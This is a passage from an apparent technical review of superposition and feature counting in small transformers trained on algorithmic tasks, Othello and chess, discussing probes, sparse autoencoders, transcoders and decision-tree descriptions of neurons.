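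The clearest results for algorithmic tasks come from reversing and sorting short sequences of numbers. Bereska and colleagues used Tracr, a tool that converts a readable program into transformer weights, and also trained transformers on the same tasks from scratch. Both kinds of network had about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. The compiled reversal network had 45 dimensions, so its ψ was about 0.3. As the researchers compressed the network into fewer dimensions, ψ rose to about 1 and leveled off. Under further compression, the number of effective features fell along with the number of dimensions, and performance eventually collapsed.

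These networks didn't use superposition even when they ran out of dimensions, so width wasn't the only reason they avoided it. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the features are active on too many inputs to share dimensions. Their explanation agrees with the toy models, but they did not test it by making the features in these tasks sparser.

They also followed a network with 48 hidden neurons as it learned addition modulo 53. Its effective number of features fell sharply when it began to answer new pairs correctly. This was a single training run, and the drop alone is not enough to determine how many features per neuron remained.

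### How the SAE affects the count

The measure assumes that each dictionary entry corresponds to one real feature, that features are directions, that they contribute independently, and that more active features matter more. SAE training can break the first assumption. On an artificial task with a limited number of meaningful features, Bereska and colleagues enlarged the dictionary from half to 16 times the layer's width. The feature count levelled off when the penalty on activity was strong enough, but kept growing when it was weak, because the SAE divided features into ever finer ones (feature splitting). A very strong penalty made the features disappear. They therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical SAE settings.

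Circles can also inflate the number of features an SAE finds. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes SAEs trained on artificial points around a circle, a setup inspired by modular addition. When several dictionary entries were available, they spread out around the circle, with no natural choice of directions. In the kind of SAE that Bereska and colleagues used, entries can't have negative activations, so covering a circle centred on zero takes at least three entries. Five frequencies could then appear as 15 or more features, although they need only ten dimensions.

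The count can also be far too low when many features are rare. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons represents ten features that are each present in half of all inputs, and 1,000 others that are each present in one input in 10,000. If all are equally strong when present, F is about 12 and ψ is 0.12. By this measure, the layer has far fewer features than neurons, even though it represents 1,010 features. In a layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, the entropy formula gave 5,600 effective features for 21,000 active dictionary entries.

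This weakness matters little for modular addition, where one rule covers every input, but it could matter a great deal for games, which have many rare combinations of pieces. The closest equivalent in modular addition occurs before grokking, when the network memorises individual training pairs. The network with 48 neurons had about 1,100 pairs to memorise, and a feature for a single pair would be extremely sparse. Bereska and colleagues think the network stored many such features in superposition until it learned the general rule. If so, a game-playing network might keep some features in superposition permanently, because no rule as short as the one for modular addition covers every position.

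## Othello-GPT: how the board is stored

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 grid. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, and the same disc can flip many times in a game, so applying these simple rules requires keeping track of the whole board.

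Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game from the earlier moves. The network is never shown the board. Each of the 60 playable squares (the four centre squares start filled) is a separate token, which doesn't indicate where the square is or which squares are next to it. The network has eight layers, a residual stream of width 512 and about 25 million parameters. Its main training set was 20 million games of random legal moves, so it learned which moves are legal but not which are good.

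The network's first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because a copy trained without a quarter of the game tree (every game that begins with one of the four possible opening moves) had an error rate of 0.02%. Playing a whole game legally is harder. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) sampled 1,000 games from the network and found that 885 were legal throughout.

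### From black and white to mine and yours

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Their linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, while always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network stores the board in a nonlinear form. If so, counting directions would be the wrong way to measure how much room the board takes up.

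Linear probes had done poorly because the squares were labelled by disc colour. The network predicts moves for both players, so the relevant label is whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the squares as mine, yours or empty, and their linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for the best linear probe using black, white and empty. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) gives almost the same accuracies for the new labels, and reports that linear probes succeed even on a network with one layer.

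A coordinate in the activations that is +1 when a certain square is mine and −1 when it is yours would explain why the old labels failed. A black disc on that square gives +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A white disc gives the reverse, so no weighted sum can separate the colours. A linear probe can still recognise empty squares, which make up about 53% of the total, and guess the colour of the rest, which would make it right about 76% of the time, close to the measured 75%. Nanda had first reported the linear board in the essay *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, which suggests that the nonlinear probes worked by combining this coordinate with whose turn it was.

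The network also uses these directions. Nanda and colleagues changed a square's state by adding the matching direction to the residual stream, then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted both missing legal moves and included illegal ones as errors. Across 1,000 test cases, flipping a disc left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Removing a disc left an average of 0.02.

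### Counting the board's dimensions

With 64 squares and three states, the probes have 192 directions. The predicted state for a square depends only on the differences between its three scores, so adding the same vector to all three directions doesn't change the prediction. Two contrasts per square are therefore enough, such as empty against occupied and mine against yours. That makes 128 contrasts, or 124 without the empty contrast for the four centre squares, which are never empty. The board therefore needs at most a quarter of the residual stream's 512 dimensions, and every contrast could have its own dimension.

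This count would be too low if the network stored the board more than once. It might, as Nanda points out in his essay, because it was trained with dropout, which encourages backup copies. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, checked for spare copies by erasing the known one. They trained a probe for each square on the residual stream after layer 5, with 99.4% accuracy, then removed the probe's two directions from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was 33%, which is chance if the three states count equally and lower than always answering "empty" would score over a typical game. This is good evidence against a second linear copy at that layer, although the test might miss a copy that only a nonlinear probe could read.

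### A shorter code for the same board

The 192 directions also have a structure in common, since "mine" means the same thing on every square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state. A whole board then becomes a single matrix,

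B = Σₛ rₛ f_y(s)ᵀ,

where y(s) is the state of square s. The probe computes B from the network's activations with a linear map, and scores state c on square s as rₛᵀB f_c.

On a board with only two squares, the squares' vectors could be (1, 0) and (0, 1). The three states can use the 120-degree arrows from the start of this subject: (1, 0) for empty, (−0.5, 0.87) for mine and (−0.5, −0.87) for yours. If the first square is mine and the second is empty, the rows of B are (−0.5, 0.87) and (1, 0). Reading the first square gives −0.5 for empty, 1 for mine and −0.5 for yours, so the probe correctly picks mine.

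Lee and colleagues found that 52 numbers per square vector and two per state vector were enough for 99% accuracy. The matrix B then has 104 entries, fewer than the 128 contrasts. The 64 square vectors can't all be at right angles in 52 dimensions, so reading one square picks up some interference from the others. Lee and colleagues describe this code as superposition. Cao and colleagues trained the same kind of probe and measured 99.20% accuracy, compared with 99.37% for separate linear probes. Across the 64 squares of a board, that is an average of 0.51 wrong squares instead of 0.40.

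Every square is always in some state, and interference is worst when many features are present together. The probe still works because it only has to choose between three states, not recover an exact value. Suppose each of 64 squares holds an independent random sign, +1 or −1, and a code keeps 52 of the 64 dimensions, with the loss spread evenly. Each sign reads back at about 0.81 of its true strength, plus noise from the other squares with a standard deviation of about 0.39. This noise reverses the sign only about 2% of the time. Real boards are even easier to read because the states of nearby squares are related.

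The shorter code doesn't show that the network itself compresses the board. As a control, Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with artificial ones, made by summing random 512-dimensional vectors, one for each square's state, and the same kind of probe again reached 99%. So 104 numbers are enough to read an Othello board, but that count doesn't measure how much space the network uses to store it. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network uses this code internally.

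They did find some structure that came from the network. About 60% of the squares with the most similar vectors were true neighbours on the board, far more than in the control. They also compared their probe with a plain compression of the 192 linear directions. The compression reached 85% accuracy with 80 dimensions and 99% with 120. The 80-dimensional version had as many learned parameters as their probe but fewer dimensions, so a lack of structure isn't the only reason for its lower score.

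Lee and colleagues also edited the code. To change a square from "yours" to "mine", they replaced its old term in B with rₛ multiplied by the "mine" vector, translated the change back into the 512-dimensional residual stream, and added it at every layer. The network's moves then matched the altered board with almost no errors, even when several squares changed at once. They tried a range of strengths for each test case, so the result reflects well-tuned edits.

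### Why sparse autoencoders miss much of the board

In every position, exactly 64 of the 192 facts about the board are true, which makes the board a poor candidate for superposition according to the toy models. A typical square is occupied about 47% of the time. If its disc is equally often mine and yours, the contrast between the two has a kurtosis of 1/0.47, about 2.1. That is below Scherlis and colleagues' cutoff of 3 for sharing dimensions, though the cutoff is only a rough guide here. To pass it, a square would have to be occupied in fewer than a third of positions, which may be true of some squares near the edge.

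The same density is a problem for SAEs, which rely on only a few features being active at once. An SAE with 1,024 entries, trained on activations after layer 6 of another Othello network of the same size, recovered only 9 of 180 board features (the 192 facts minus those for the centre squares). An entry counted as a success if, in more than 90% of comparisons, it was more active on a position with the feature than on one without it. All nine entries detected empty squares, which are the easiest part of the board to compute because a square is empty if nobody has played there. Linear probes met the same standard for all 180 features.

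Part of the failure came from the set-up. The network had trained on only 640,000 games and chose an illegal move 5% of the time. The SAE also used the same weights to encode and decode. Using separate weights and an earlier layer raised the total to 33. However, SAEs trained on activations after layer 6 of Li and colleagues' original network gave results very similar to the first ones, so the weaker network can't be the whole explanation.

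A more likely cause is that the SAE's training penalises total activity, which favours entries that combine several directions. Suppose five squares have directions at right angles, and each is active with strength 1. Representing them with five entries takes a total activity of 5, while a single entry pointing along their sum takes only √5, or about 2.2. The SAE did learn an entry that was most active when the five squares F2 to F6 all held white discs. Such an entry describes the board accurately, but it is not evidence that the network has a separate feature for that combination of discs.

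Larger dictionaries have not fully solved the problem. Cao and colleagues tested many SAEs of eight types, each with 8,192 entries, on how well the best single entry tracked each square's state. The best scores were near 0.5, out of a possible 0.667. An SAE's failure to find the board is weak evidence about whether the network stores it in superposition, because the linear probes show that the board is there and takes up at most 128 dimensions.

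### What else fills the residual stream

Storing the board leaves at least 384 dimensions for everything else. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one disc cut the errors on the altered board from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network uses this information. Singh and colleagues trained probes for the square just played. The network must also score the 60 possible next moves and keep some track of how far the game has progressed.

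The table adds up these features, counting one dimension for each. It also gives the known directions in a smaller network of width 256, trained on 6 × 6 Othello.

| Feature | Othello-GPT (width 512) | 6 × 6 network (width 256) |
|---|---|---|
| Square is empty | 60 | 32 |
| Disc is mine or yours | 64 | 36 |
| Move just played | 60 | 32 |
| Disc just flipped | 60 | not counted |
| Score for each next move | 60 | 32 |
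| Position in the game | 59 | 31 |
| Total | 363 | 163 |

Both totals fit within the width. The tally for the smaller network omits flipped discs, but including them would bring it to at most 195, since corner discs can never flip and the other squares add only 32 directions. The counts in some rows are probably too high. In the 6 × 6 network, the directions for individual positions in the game had no visible meaning by the third layer, but a probe could still tell odd turns from even ones perfectly. The network may therefore use only a few dimensions for these positions, rather than the 31 counted.

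Some directions overlap even when the network has enough room to keep them all at right angles. In the 6 × 6 network, the direction that raises the score for playing A1 overlaps strongly with those for "A1 is empty", "B2 is yours" and "C3 is mine". Together these three facts make A1 a legal move, because a disc there would trap the one on B2. This overlap helps the network compute its answer and would be useful at any network width. Nanda warns in his essay that it is hard to distinguish from interference due to superposition, so the angles between directions are not enough to show whether the network uses superposition.

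A successful probe can also lead researchers to count a feature the network doesn't have. Cao and colleagues trained a probe to tell from the activations whether the latest move was legal, and it was right 89% of the time. But every move in the training games was legal, so a feature for illegal moves would not have helped the network predict them. The probe may instead be detecting how an illegal move, such as placing a disc on an occupied square, affects other features.

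The greater risk is that the list of features is too short. Nanda and colleagues found signs of missing features in the second half of the game. From about move 30, the network often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the full board right. They suggest that it may use shortcuts, such as checking whether an empty square is surrounded by the player's own discs. The network still uses its stored board at this stage, because editing that board late in the game changed the predicted moves with an average of only 0.11 errors. Any such shortcuts would be additional features that nobody has counted.

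In an essay, Nanda guesses that the residual stream does use superposition, partly because the eight layers have 16,384 neurons in total, all writing to the same 512 dimensions. But the number of neurons is weak evidence of the number of features in the residual stream, because many neurons can write to the same direction. In the modular addition network, 512 neurons produced an output with only ten important directions.

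The essay's other reason is the number of lines of discs that can make a move legal. A move is legal if it traps at least one line, and each possible line has a starting square, a direction and a length. There are 960 of them, excluding those that start on the four centre squares. Storing a separate feature for each line in the residual stream would require superposition, because the stream has only 512 dimensions. But each layer has 2,048 neurons, so the network could instead use a separate neuron to detect each line and add directly to the score for the corresponding move. The residual stream would then need to hold only the 60 move scores.

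## Othello-GPT: what single neurons respond to

Othello-GPT has enough neurons to give each of the 960 lines of discs its own detector, but training won't necessarily produce these detectors. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023), Nanda acknowledged that the network might have far more neurons than useful features. He proposed checking whether its neurons matched the toy models, in which important features have their own neurons and some unrelated features share neurons.

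Nanda's main example was neuron 1393 in layer 5 (L5N1393). Layers are numbered 0 to 7, and each square is named by a row letter and a column number. The neuron activated most strongly when C0 was empty, D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held one of the player's own. These squares lie on a diagonal, so C0 was a legal move. Nanda had first noticed the neuron while comparing two games that differed only in the last move, which made C0 legal in one and illegal in the other. Copying this single neuron's activation from the first game to the second restored 75% of the difference in C0's score.

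Other evidence was less clear. The neuron also slightly raised the score for D1, which can't be a legal move if a disc is already there. Nearly all the high activations came from positions with the diagonal, but some positions with it had negative activations. Nanda thought the neuron might still be monosemantic, responding to a narrower feature that he hadn't identified.

### A rule that is usually right

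The network has to compute who owns each disc before it can find the legal moves. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces part of this calculation to the neuron L1N421. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the network's representation of the board towards "yours" on B4, C4 and D4. This is usually right, because a disc on A4 often traps discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4.

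Two neurons in layer 0 help determine when L1N421 activates. L0N260 responds to a move at A4 and helps activate L1N421. L0N377 suppresses L1N421 if B4 is still empty. L0N377 depends on three attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier moves to later ones.

In 13 of the 50 games examined, B4 or C4 did not belong to the opponent after the move at A4. In six of these games, at least one of the two squares was empty, and the neuron stayed inactive. In the other seven, at least one held a disc of the player about to move, but the neuron activated anyway and shifted the model's internal representation of the board in the wrong direction. This delayed the correct answer, in some games until layer 4.

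These seven errors don't make the neuron polysemantic. It still responds to one configuration in one part of the board, and the errors arise because that configuration doesn't always indicate who owns the discs. Someone who had labelled the neuron "B4 and C4 were just flipped" would find seven activations that the label doesn't explain and might wrongly suspect a second feature.

In the game where the trace began, the rule also accounted for only 20–25% of the change that made the network treat C4 as "yours". Two other neurons in the same layer contributed substantially, and their rules overlap with this one because both also push squares below A4 towards "yours".

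L1N421's rule doesn't carry over to other parts of the board, so the network needs separate rules there. One hypothesis is that it computes the whole board by adding up many local rules, a "bag of heuristics", with later rules correcting the errors of earlier ones. A transformer processes all the moves in parallel, so it can't start from the finished board of the previous move, as a conventional program would. Approximate rules are one way around this limit, but they also increase the number of features, even though Othello's official rules are short.

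### Neurons for legal moves and for the stage of the game

Later layers contain neurons that detect legal moves. Researchers used the F1 score to measure how well each neuron detected lines of discs. The score is 1 if the neuron is active in every position with one of its lines and in no others. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. Such a neuron could respond to several lines, provided they all made the same move legal. Of these 610 neurons, the ones in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the 1,036 lines on the board. That total includes 76 lines that start on the centre squares, where nobody can play.

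A neuron that responds to three different lines starting at G1 can still be monosemantic, because "G1 is a legal move" is a single feature. But the search can't show how common such neurons are compared with polysemantic ones, because it excluded any neuron whose lines made different moves legal. The researchers used this filter because a neuron active in every position would otherwise have counted as a perfect detector of all the lines together.

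They also removed these neurons one at a time. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the neuron's own move by an average of 1.5% and raised the probability of each other square by 0.03%. The second figure follows almost automatically from the first, because probabilities add up to 1 and a loss of 1.5% shared among 59 other squares gives each about 0.025%. It therefore doesn't prove that the neurons serve only one move. A neuron that also supported one other move could easily go unnoticed in this average.

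Removing one of these neurons in layer 7 raised the probability of its move by 15% on average. These neurons suppress legal moves instead of promoting them. This may serve to even out the probabilities, since the best prediction for random games gives every legal move the same probability.

Other neurons respond mainly to how far the game has progressed, regardless of the moves played. This information is useful because corner and edge squares are rarely legal early in the game. These neurons can look polysemantic because the boards that activate them may have little else in common.

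### Describing neurons with decision trees

Singh and colleagues extended the search from lines of discs to any short rule about the board. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, which sorts positions by a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts one activation for each resulting group. The trees used up to four questions in a row and were trained on 6,000 games. The questions could draw on 320 facts about whether each square was mine, yours or empty, which square the last move filled, and which discs it flipped.

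Each path through the tree to a high activation gives a rule that joins several facts with AND, such as "C0 is empty AND D1 is yours AND E2 is mine". If several paths lead to high activations, the neuron's full description joins these rules with OR.

Singh and colleagues measured each tree's accuracy by R², the share of the variance in the neuron's activation that the tree explains. In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) had an R² above 0.7. A weighted sum of a few facts predicted activations less well, which suggests that many neurons respond to combinations of facts.

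To check that the trees captured what the neurons contribute, Singh and colleagues replaced every neuron above the 0.7 cutoff with its tree's prediction, in several layers at once. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons, or fixing them at their average activations, sharply reduced performance, especially in layers 5 and 6. They left out layer 7, which they thought was mainly cleaning up the final output.

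A more targeted test used two lines for each of the 60 playable squares, one diagonal and one along a row or column. Both lines covered three squares and made the same move legal. The researchers zeroed the neurons whose rules matched one of the lines, then compared how far the move's probability fell in positions with only that line and in control positions with only the other.

| Effect on the move's probability | Matching line, 60 squares | Control, 60 squares | Matching line, 48 squares | Control, 48 squares |
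|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The 48 squares exclude the 12 next to the centre, where the effect was less specific. For the 48, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value about ten times as often with the matching line as in the controls. This is good evidence that the network uses the neurons roughly as their trees describe. But the description is incomplete, because the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two-thirds of cases with the matching line.

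The control positions don't test whether a neuron is monosemantic, because both lines support the same move. If the neuron also helped the model identify a legal move on the other side of the board, this experiment would not detect it.

### Why a good fit doesn't prove monosemanticity

A tree can describe a polysemantic neuron very well. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 when either of two unrelated three-square lines is present, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that each of the six facts involved is true half the time, independently of the others. The activation then has a variance of 0.179.

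The tree can begin with the first square of one line. If that square doesn't match, the three remaining questions are enough to check the whole other line. The tree makes errors only when the first line is partly present and it runs out of questions. These errors leave a variance of 0.027 unexplained, so the tree's R² is about 0.85, well above the cutoff.

A neuron that responds only to one line of five squares (an empty square, three opposing discs and one of the player's own) is monosemantic, but four questions can't check all five squares. Under the same assumptions, its R² is only 0.48, so it would fail the test that the polysemantic neuron passed. The exact scores would differ in practice because real facts about a board are neither independent nor equally common, but a real tree could still lead to both kinds of mistake.

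Some of the 913 well-described neurons may therefore be polysemantic. A better test of monosemanticity would check whether all the rules joined by OR in a neuron's description make the same move legal or update the same part of the board. Singh and colleagues did not report how many neurons combine unrelated rules, but the trees they released could be used for this test.

Neurons that activate under the same conditions can have different functions, depending on what they write to the residual stream. Singh and colleagues examined the four neurons whose activations best matched "G2 was just flipped". Two of them wrote "G2 is yours" to the stored board, while the other two had different functions related to G2. A tree that predicts only when a neuron is active can't distinguish these functions.

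The other 1,135 neurons in layer 5 are equally hard to classify. Some may respond to several unrelated features because of superposition. Others may follow rules with more than four conditions, take part in calculations that involve several neurons, or track a continuous quantity. A neuron that tracks the stage of the game would probably score badly, because the move number was not among the 320 facts and four questions are not enough to count the discs.

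### Sparse dictionaries in smaller networks

If superposition does mix features on single neurons, a sparse dictionary might separate them. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on an Othello network with six layers, a residual stream of width 128 and 512 neurons per layer. They trained a dictionary of 1,024 entries on the output of each attention and MLP layer. Entries from early layers mostly represented the latest move, those from middle layers the state of the board, and those from late layers empty squares and legal moves.

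To trace how entries activate one another, He and colleagues treated the nonlinear function in each MLP layer as multiplying each neuron's input by a factor, which they fixed at its value for the position in question. This makes the layer linear, so the contributions of earlier entries add up. For 180 entries, they compared the five most important contributors under this method with the five found by removing entries directly. The overlap between the two lists, as a share of all the entries on either, averaged 0.68.

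In one position, He and colleagues traced how the network detected that a disc had just flipped. Three entries in layer 0's attention output corresponded to three moves along a line, which had placed a white disc, a black disc and another white disc. Together they activated an entry in layer 1's MLP output for the middle disc having turned white, which the paper describes as an AND operation. He and colleagues also found many entries with nearly the same meaning, although they had trained the network without dropout, so dropout is not the only possible reason for overlapping rules like those around L1N421.

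*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) scored such entries systematically. The network had the same width and the same number of layers and neurons, but played on a 6 × 6 board. Zhang trained a transcoder and an SAE for each layer, both with 8,192 units. Substituting any one of them into the network kept the accuracy of legal-move predictions above 99.2%, compared with 99.62% for the original. Zhang then trained decision trees to predict when each unit was active from about 700 facts about the game, with up to ten questions in a row.

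| Layer | Transcoder units with F1 above 0.99 | Transcoder units with F1 above 0.90 | SAE units with F1 above 0.99 | Transcoder units active at once | Transcoder units needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% | 14 | 291 |
| 1 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 10 | 205 |
| 2 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% | 17 | 743 |
| 3 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% | 19 | 301 |
| 4 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% | 30 | 265 |
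| 5 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% | 228 | 800 |

The last column gives the number of units Zhang had to keep for the network to predict legal moves with about 99.5% accuracy. In four of the six layers, this was well below the 512 neurons that the transcoder replaced, so those layers may not need superposition among their neurons. The larger numbers in layers 2 and 5 are weaker evidence that those layers do need it, because a dictionary can contain several copies of one feature. One unit in layer 2, which detected a nearly full board, had 29 duplicates.

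Zhang also tested whether the network uses these features, but intervened in only one game. In one intervention, swapping the activations of two layer 0 units made the network respond as if the last move had been on a different square. The probability of a move that would be legal only after the false move rose from 0.05% to 14.1%.

Zhang argues that superposition limited Singh and colleagues' decision trees to an R² of about 0.8, and that separating the features raised the scores above 0.99. The comparison doesn't support this claim. R² measures how well a tree predicts the strength of an activation, while Zhang's F1 score measures only how well it predicts whether a unit is on or off. Zhang's trees could also be more than twice as deep, and the network Zhang studied played on a smaller board. A fair test would score the neurons and the transcoder units of the same network in the same way.

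The F1 scores may also be too high for rare features, because Zhang tested the trees on samples balanced between positions where a unit was on and positions where it was off. Suppose a unit is on in 1% of positions, and its tree is right 99% of the time both when the unit is on and when it is off. The tree's F1 score on a balanced sample is 0.99. But across ordinary positions, half of its positive predictions would be wrong, and the score would be about 0.66.

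### Early and late layers

Zhang concludes that features become harder to interpret with depth, whereas Singh and colleagues found that the neurons easiest to describe were in layers 5 and 6 of an eight-layer network. Part of the difference comes from what they measured. Many of the simplest units in Zhang's layer 0 only record whether someone has played on a certain square, which a decision tree can check with one test. Singh and colleagues' late neurons detect lines of discs, which takes several tests but still fits a short rule.

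The trend across layers also depends on the cutoff. The share of Zhang's transcoder units with an F1 score above 0.99 falls with each layer, but the share above 0.90 falls only until layer 3 and then rises to 71% in layer 5. Many late units therefore follow a rule approximately, although Zhang notes that most of their trees are too deep and complex for a person to understand.

The last layer of Zhang's network may also have a different function from layers 5 and 6 of Othello-GPT. It has to produce the final scores for all the moves, as layer 7 does in Othello-GPT, and Singh and colleagues left layer 7 out of their replacement experiment.

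Sparse dictionaries also work less well in the late layers. An average of 228 of Zhang's transcoder units were active in the last layer, compared with at most 30 in any other. He et al. similarly found that the number of active dictionary entries approached 128, the network's width, in some late MLP layers. They attribute this mainly to Othello's features being present much more often than features in language, but acknowledge that their penalty on activity may have been too weak.

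If the late features are this common, the toy models predict that they will share dimensions less, so the lack of short rules in the last layer is poor evidence of superposition. A dictionary that uses 228 active units to describe a vector of 128 numbers does not give a sparse description, so its units may not correspond to the network's features at all.

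## Chess-GPT: a language model trained on chess games

A network has more to track in chess than in Othello. Chess has twelve kinds of piece instead of two colours of disc, the pieces move, and a move's legality can depend on a piece at the far end of the board. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a transformer on 16 million human games to test whether it would still represent the board.

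Chess-GPT takes a game as text in standard chess notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicts the next character, so one move takes several predictions. Its vocabulary has 32 characters. Karvonen trained an 8-layer version with 25 million parameters and a 16-layer version with 50 million. Both have a residual stream of width 512, the same as Othello-GPT. Their moves were legal 99.6% and 99.8% of the time, respectively, and they scored 46% and 64% against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish. In a sample of 100 games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn, so memorised games can't explain the legal moves.

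### What linear probes recover

Karvonen's probes classified each square as one of 13 states (empty, or one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player). They classified 99.1% of squares correctly on the 8-layer version and 99.6% on the 16-layer version, an average of about 0.6 and 0.3 errors per board. Probes on untrained copies with random weights reached about 75%, much of which is easy to achieve because many squares are empty or still hold their starting piece. For individual kinds of piece, F1 scores were between 0.97 and 1.00 on the trained 8-layer network and between 0.48 and 0.68 on the untrained one.

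To test whether the network uses these directions, Karvonen found a piece it was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square. If the network uses the direction, it should then play as if the piece were gone. Without the edit, only about 41% of sampled moves were legal on a board with the piece removed, mostly because the network kept moving the missing piece. The edit raised this to 90.4% for the 8-layer version and 92.0% for the 16-layer version.

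In one example, deleting a pawn on c2 also made the other pawns harder to read. Overlapping directions would have this effect. But the probe's direction may also partly encode other pawns, because when a pawn is still on c2, the game is often at an early stage and the neighbouring pawns haven't moved either.

The network also represents things that aren't on the board, so a count of only its board features is too low. Probes distinguished games between players rated below 1550 from games between players rated above 2050 with about 90% accuracy, compared with 70% for probes on untrained networks. Adding a "high skill" direction raised the 16-layer version's score against Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves.

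### Counting pieces on squares

Ten of the twelve kinds of piece can stand on any of the 64 squares. Pawns can't stand on the first or last row, which leaves 48 squares for each colour's pawns. That makes 10 × 64 + 2 × 48 = 736 piece-on-square facts, and a square is empty when none of its facts holds. If each fact had its own direction, Chess-GPT would need 1.44 directions per dimension. The Othello board needs at most 128 contrasts, or 0.25 per dimension at the same width.

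Chess facts are also much sparser than Othello facts. At most 32 of the 736 chess facts (4.3%) can be true at once, whereas in an average Othello position, about 30 of the 128 facts about whose disc is where (23%) are true. A yes-or-no fact that is true 4.3% of the time has a kurtosis of about 21 after its mean is subtracted, far above Scherlis and colleagues' cutoff of 3 for sharing dimensions. A typical Othello square falls below that cutoff. Many chess facts also exclude each other, since a square holds only one piece and each player has only one king. By the standards of the toy models, the chess board is a good candidate for superposition.

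The count doesn't prove that Chess-GPT uses superposition, because the network could describe each square with fewer features. It could use one coordinate for each kind of piece, regardless of owner, and one for ownership, which is +1 for the player about to move, −1 for the opponent and 0 for an empty square. This would take seven coordinates on 48 squares and six on the other 16, or 432 in total, few enough to all be at right angles to one another in 512 dimensions.

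A linear probe could still recover all 736 facts from this code. To find "my knight", it would add the knight coordinate to the ownership coordinate. The sum is 2 for the player's own knight, 1 for the player's other pieces, 0 for an enemy knight or an empty square, and −1 for other enemy pieces, so a cutoff of 1.5 always separates the player's own knight from the rest. Codes that also share structure between squares, like the one Lee and colleagues fitted to Othello, could be even shorter.

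There is some evidence for such a code in another chess transformer. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained one probe for the kind of piece on each square, one for its colour and one for both together. The combined probe's weights for "white knight", for example, were close to the sum of the other probes' weights for "white" and "knight", and the sum for the correct colour and kind was always the closest match.

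However, the fact that the correct sum matches best is weak evidence for a factored code. Suppose the network had twelve separate directions at right angles for a square's possible pieces, and each probe added up the directions of the pieces it covers. The cosine similarity between "white knight" and the correct sum, "white" plus "knight", would be 2/√10, or about 0.63, compared with 0.32 if only the colour or only the kind were right. The correct sum would match best even though the network had no separate features for colour and kind. The closeness of the match does favour a factored code, and Davis and colleagues describe the sum as a good approximation. Their network also has a width of 768, enough to give each of the 736 facts its own dimension, so it may have had less need than Chess-GPT to share dimensions among facts.

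All of this concerns the residual stream. Each layer of Chess-GPT has 2,048 neurons, so representing the board facts alone wouldn't require polysemantic neurons.

### A benchmark for sparse autoencoders

A short program can work out the true state of a chess or Othello game, so researchers can check an SAE's dictionary against it automatically. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) wrote code to check about 1,000 properties, ranging from "there is a knight on f3" to "a piece is pinned". They devised two scores and trained more than 500 SAEs for each game, with dictionaries of 4,096 or 8,192 entries, on activations after layer 6 of Othello-GPT and the 8-layer Chess-GPT.

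Coverage measures how well single entries match single properties. For each property, it takes the highest F1 score of any entry, then averages these scores over all properties. Board reconstruction combines entries to predict the board. It uses every entry that is right at least 95% of the time when it indicates a certain piece on a certain square, even if the entry misses many positions with that piece there. It then compares the combined prediction with the real board.

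Suppose one entry is active when a knight is on f3 and a pawn is on e4, and another when the knight is on f3 but the pawn isn't on e4. If the two cases are equally common, each entry detects half of the positions with a knight on f3 and has no false positives, for an F1 score of 0.67. Coverage for "knight on f3" is then 0.67, although the two entries together identify exactly the positions with a knight on f3.

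The table gives the best scores for the positions of pieces and discs.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

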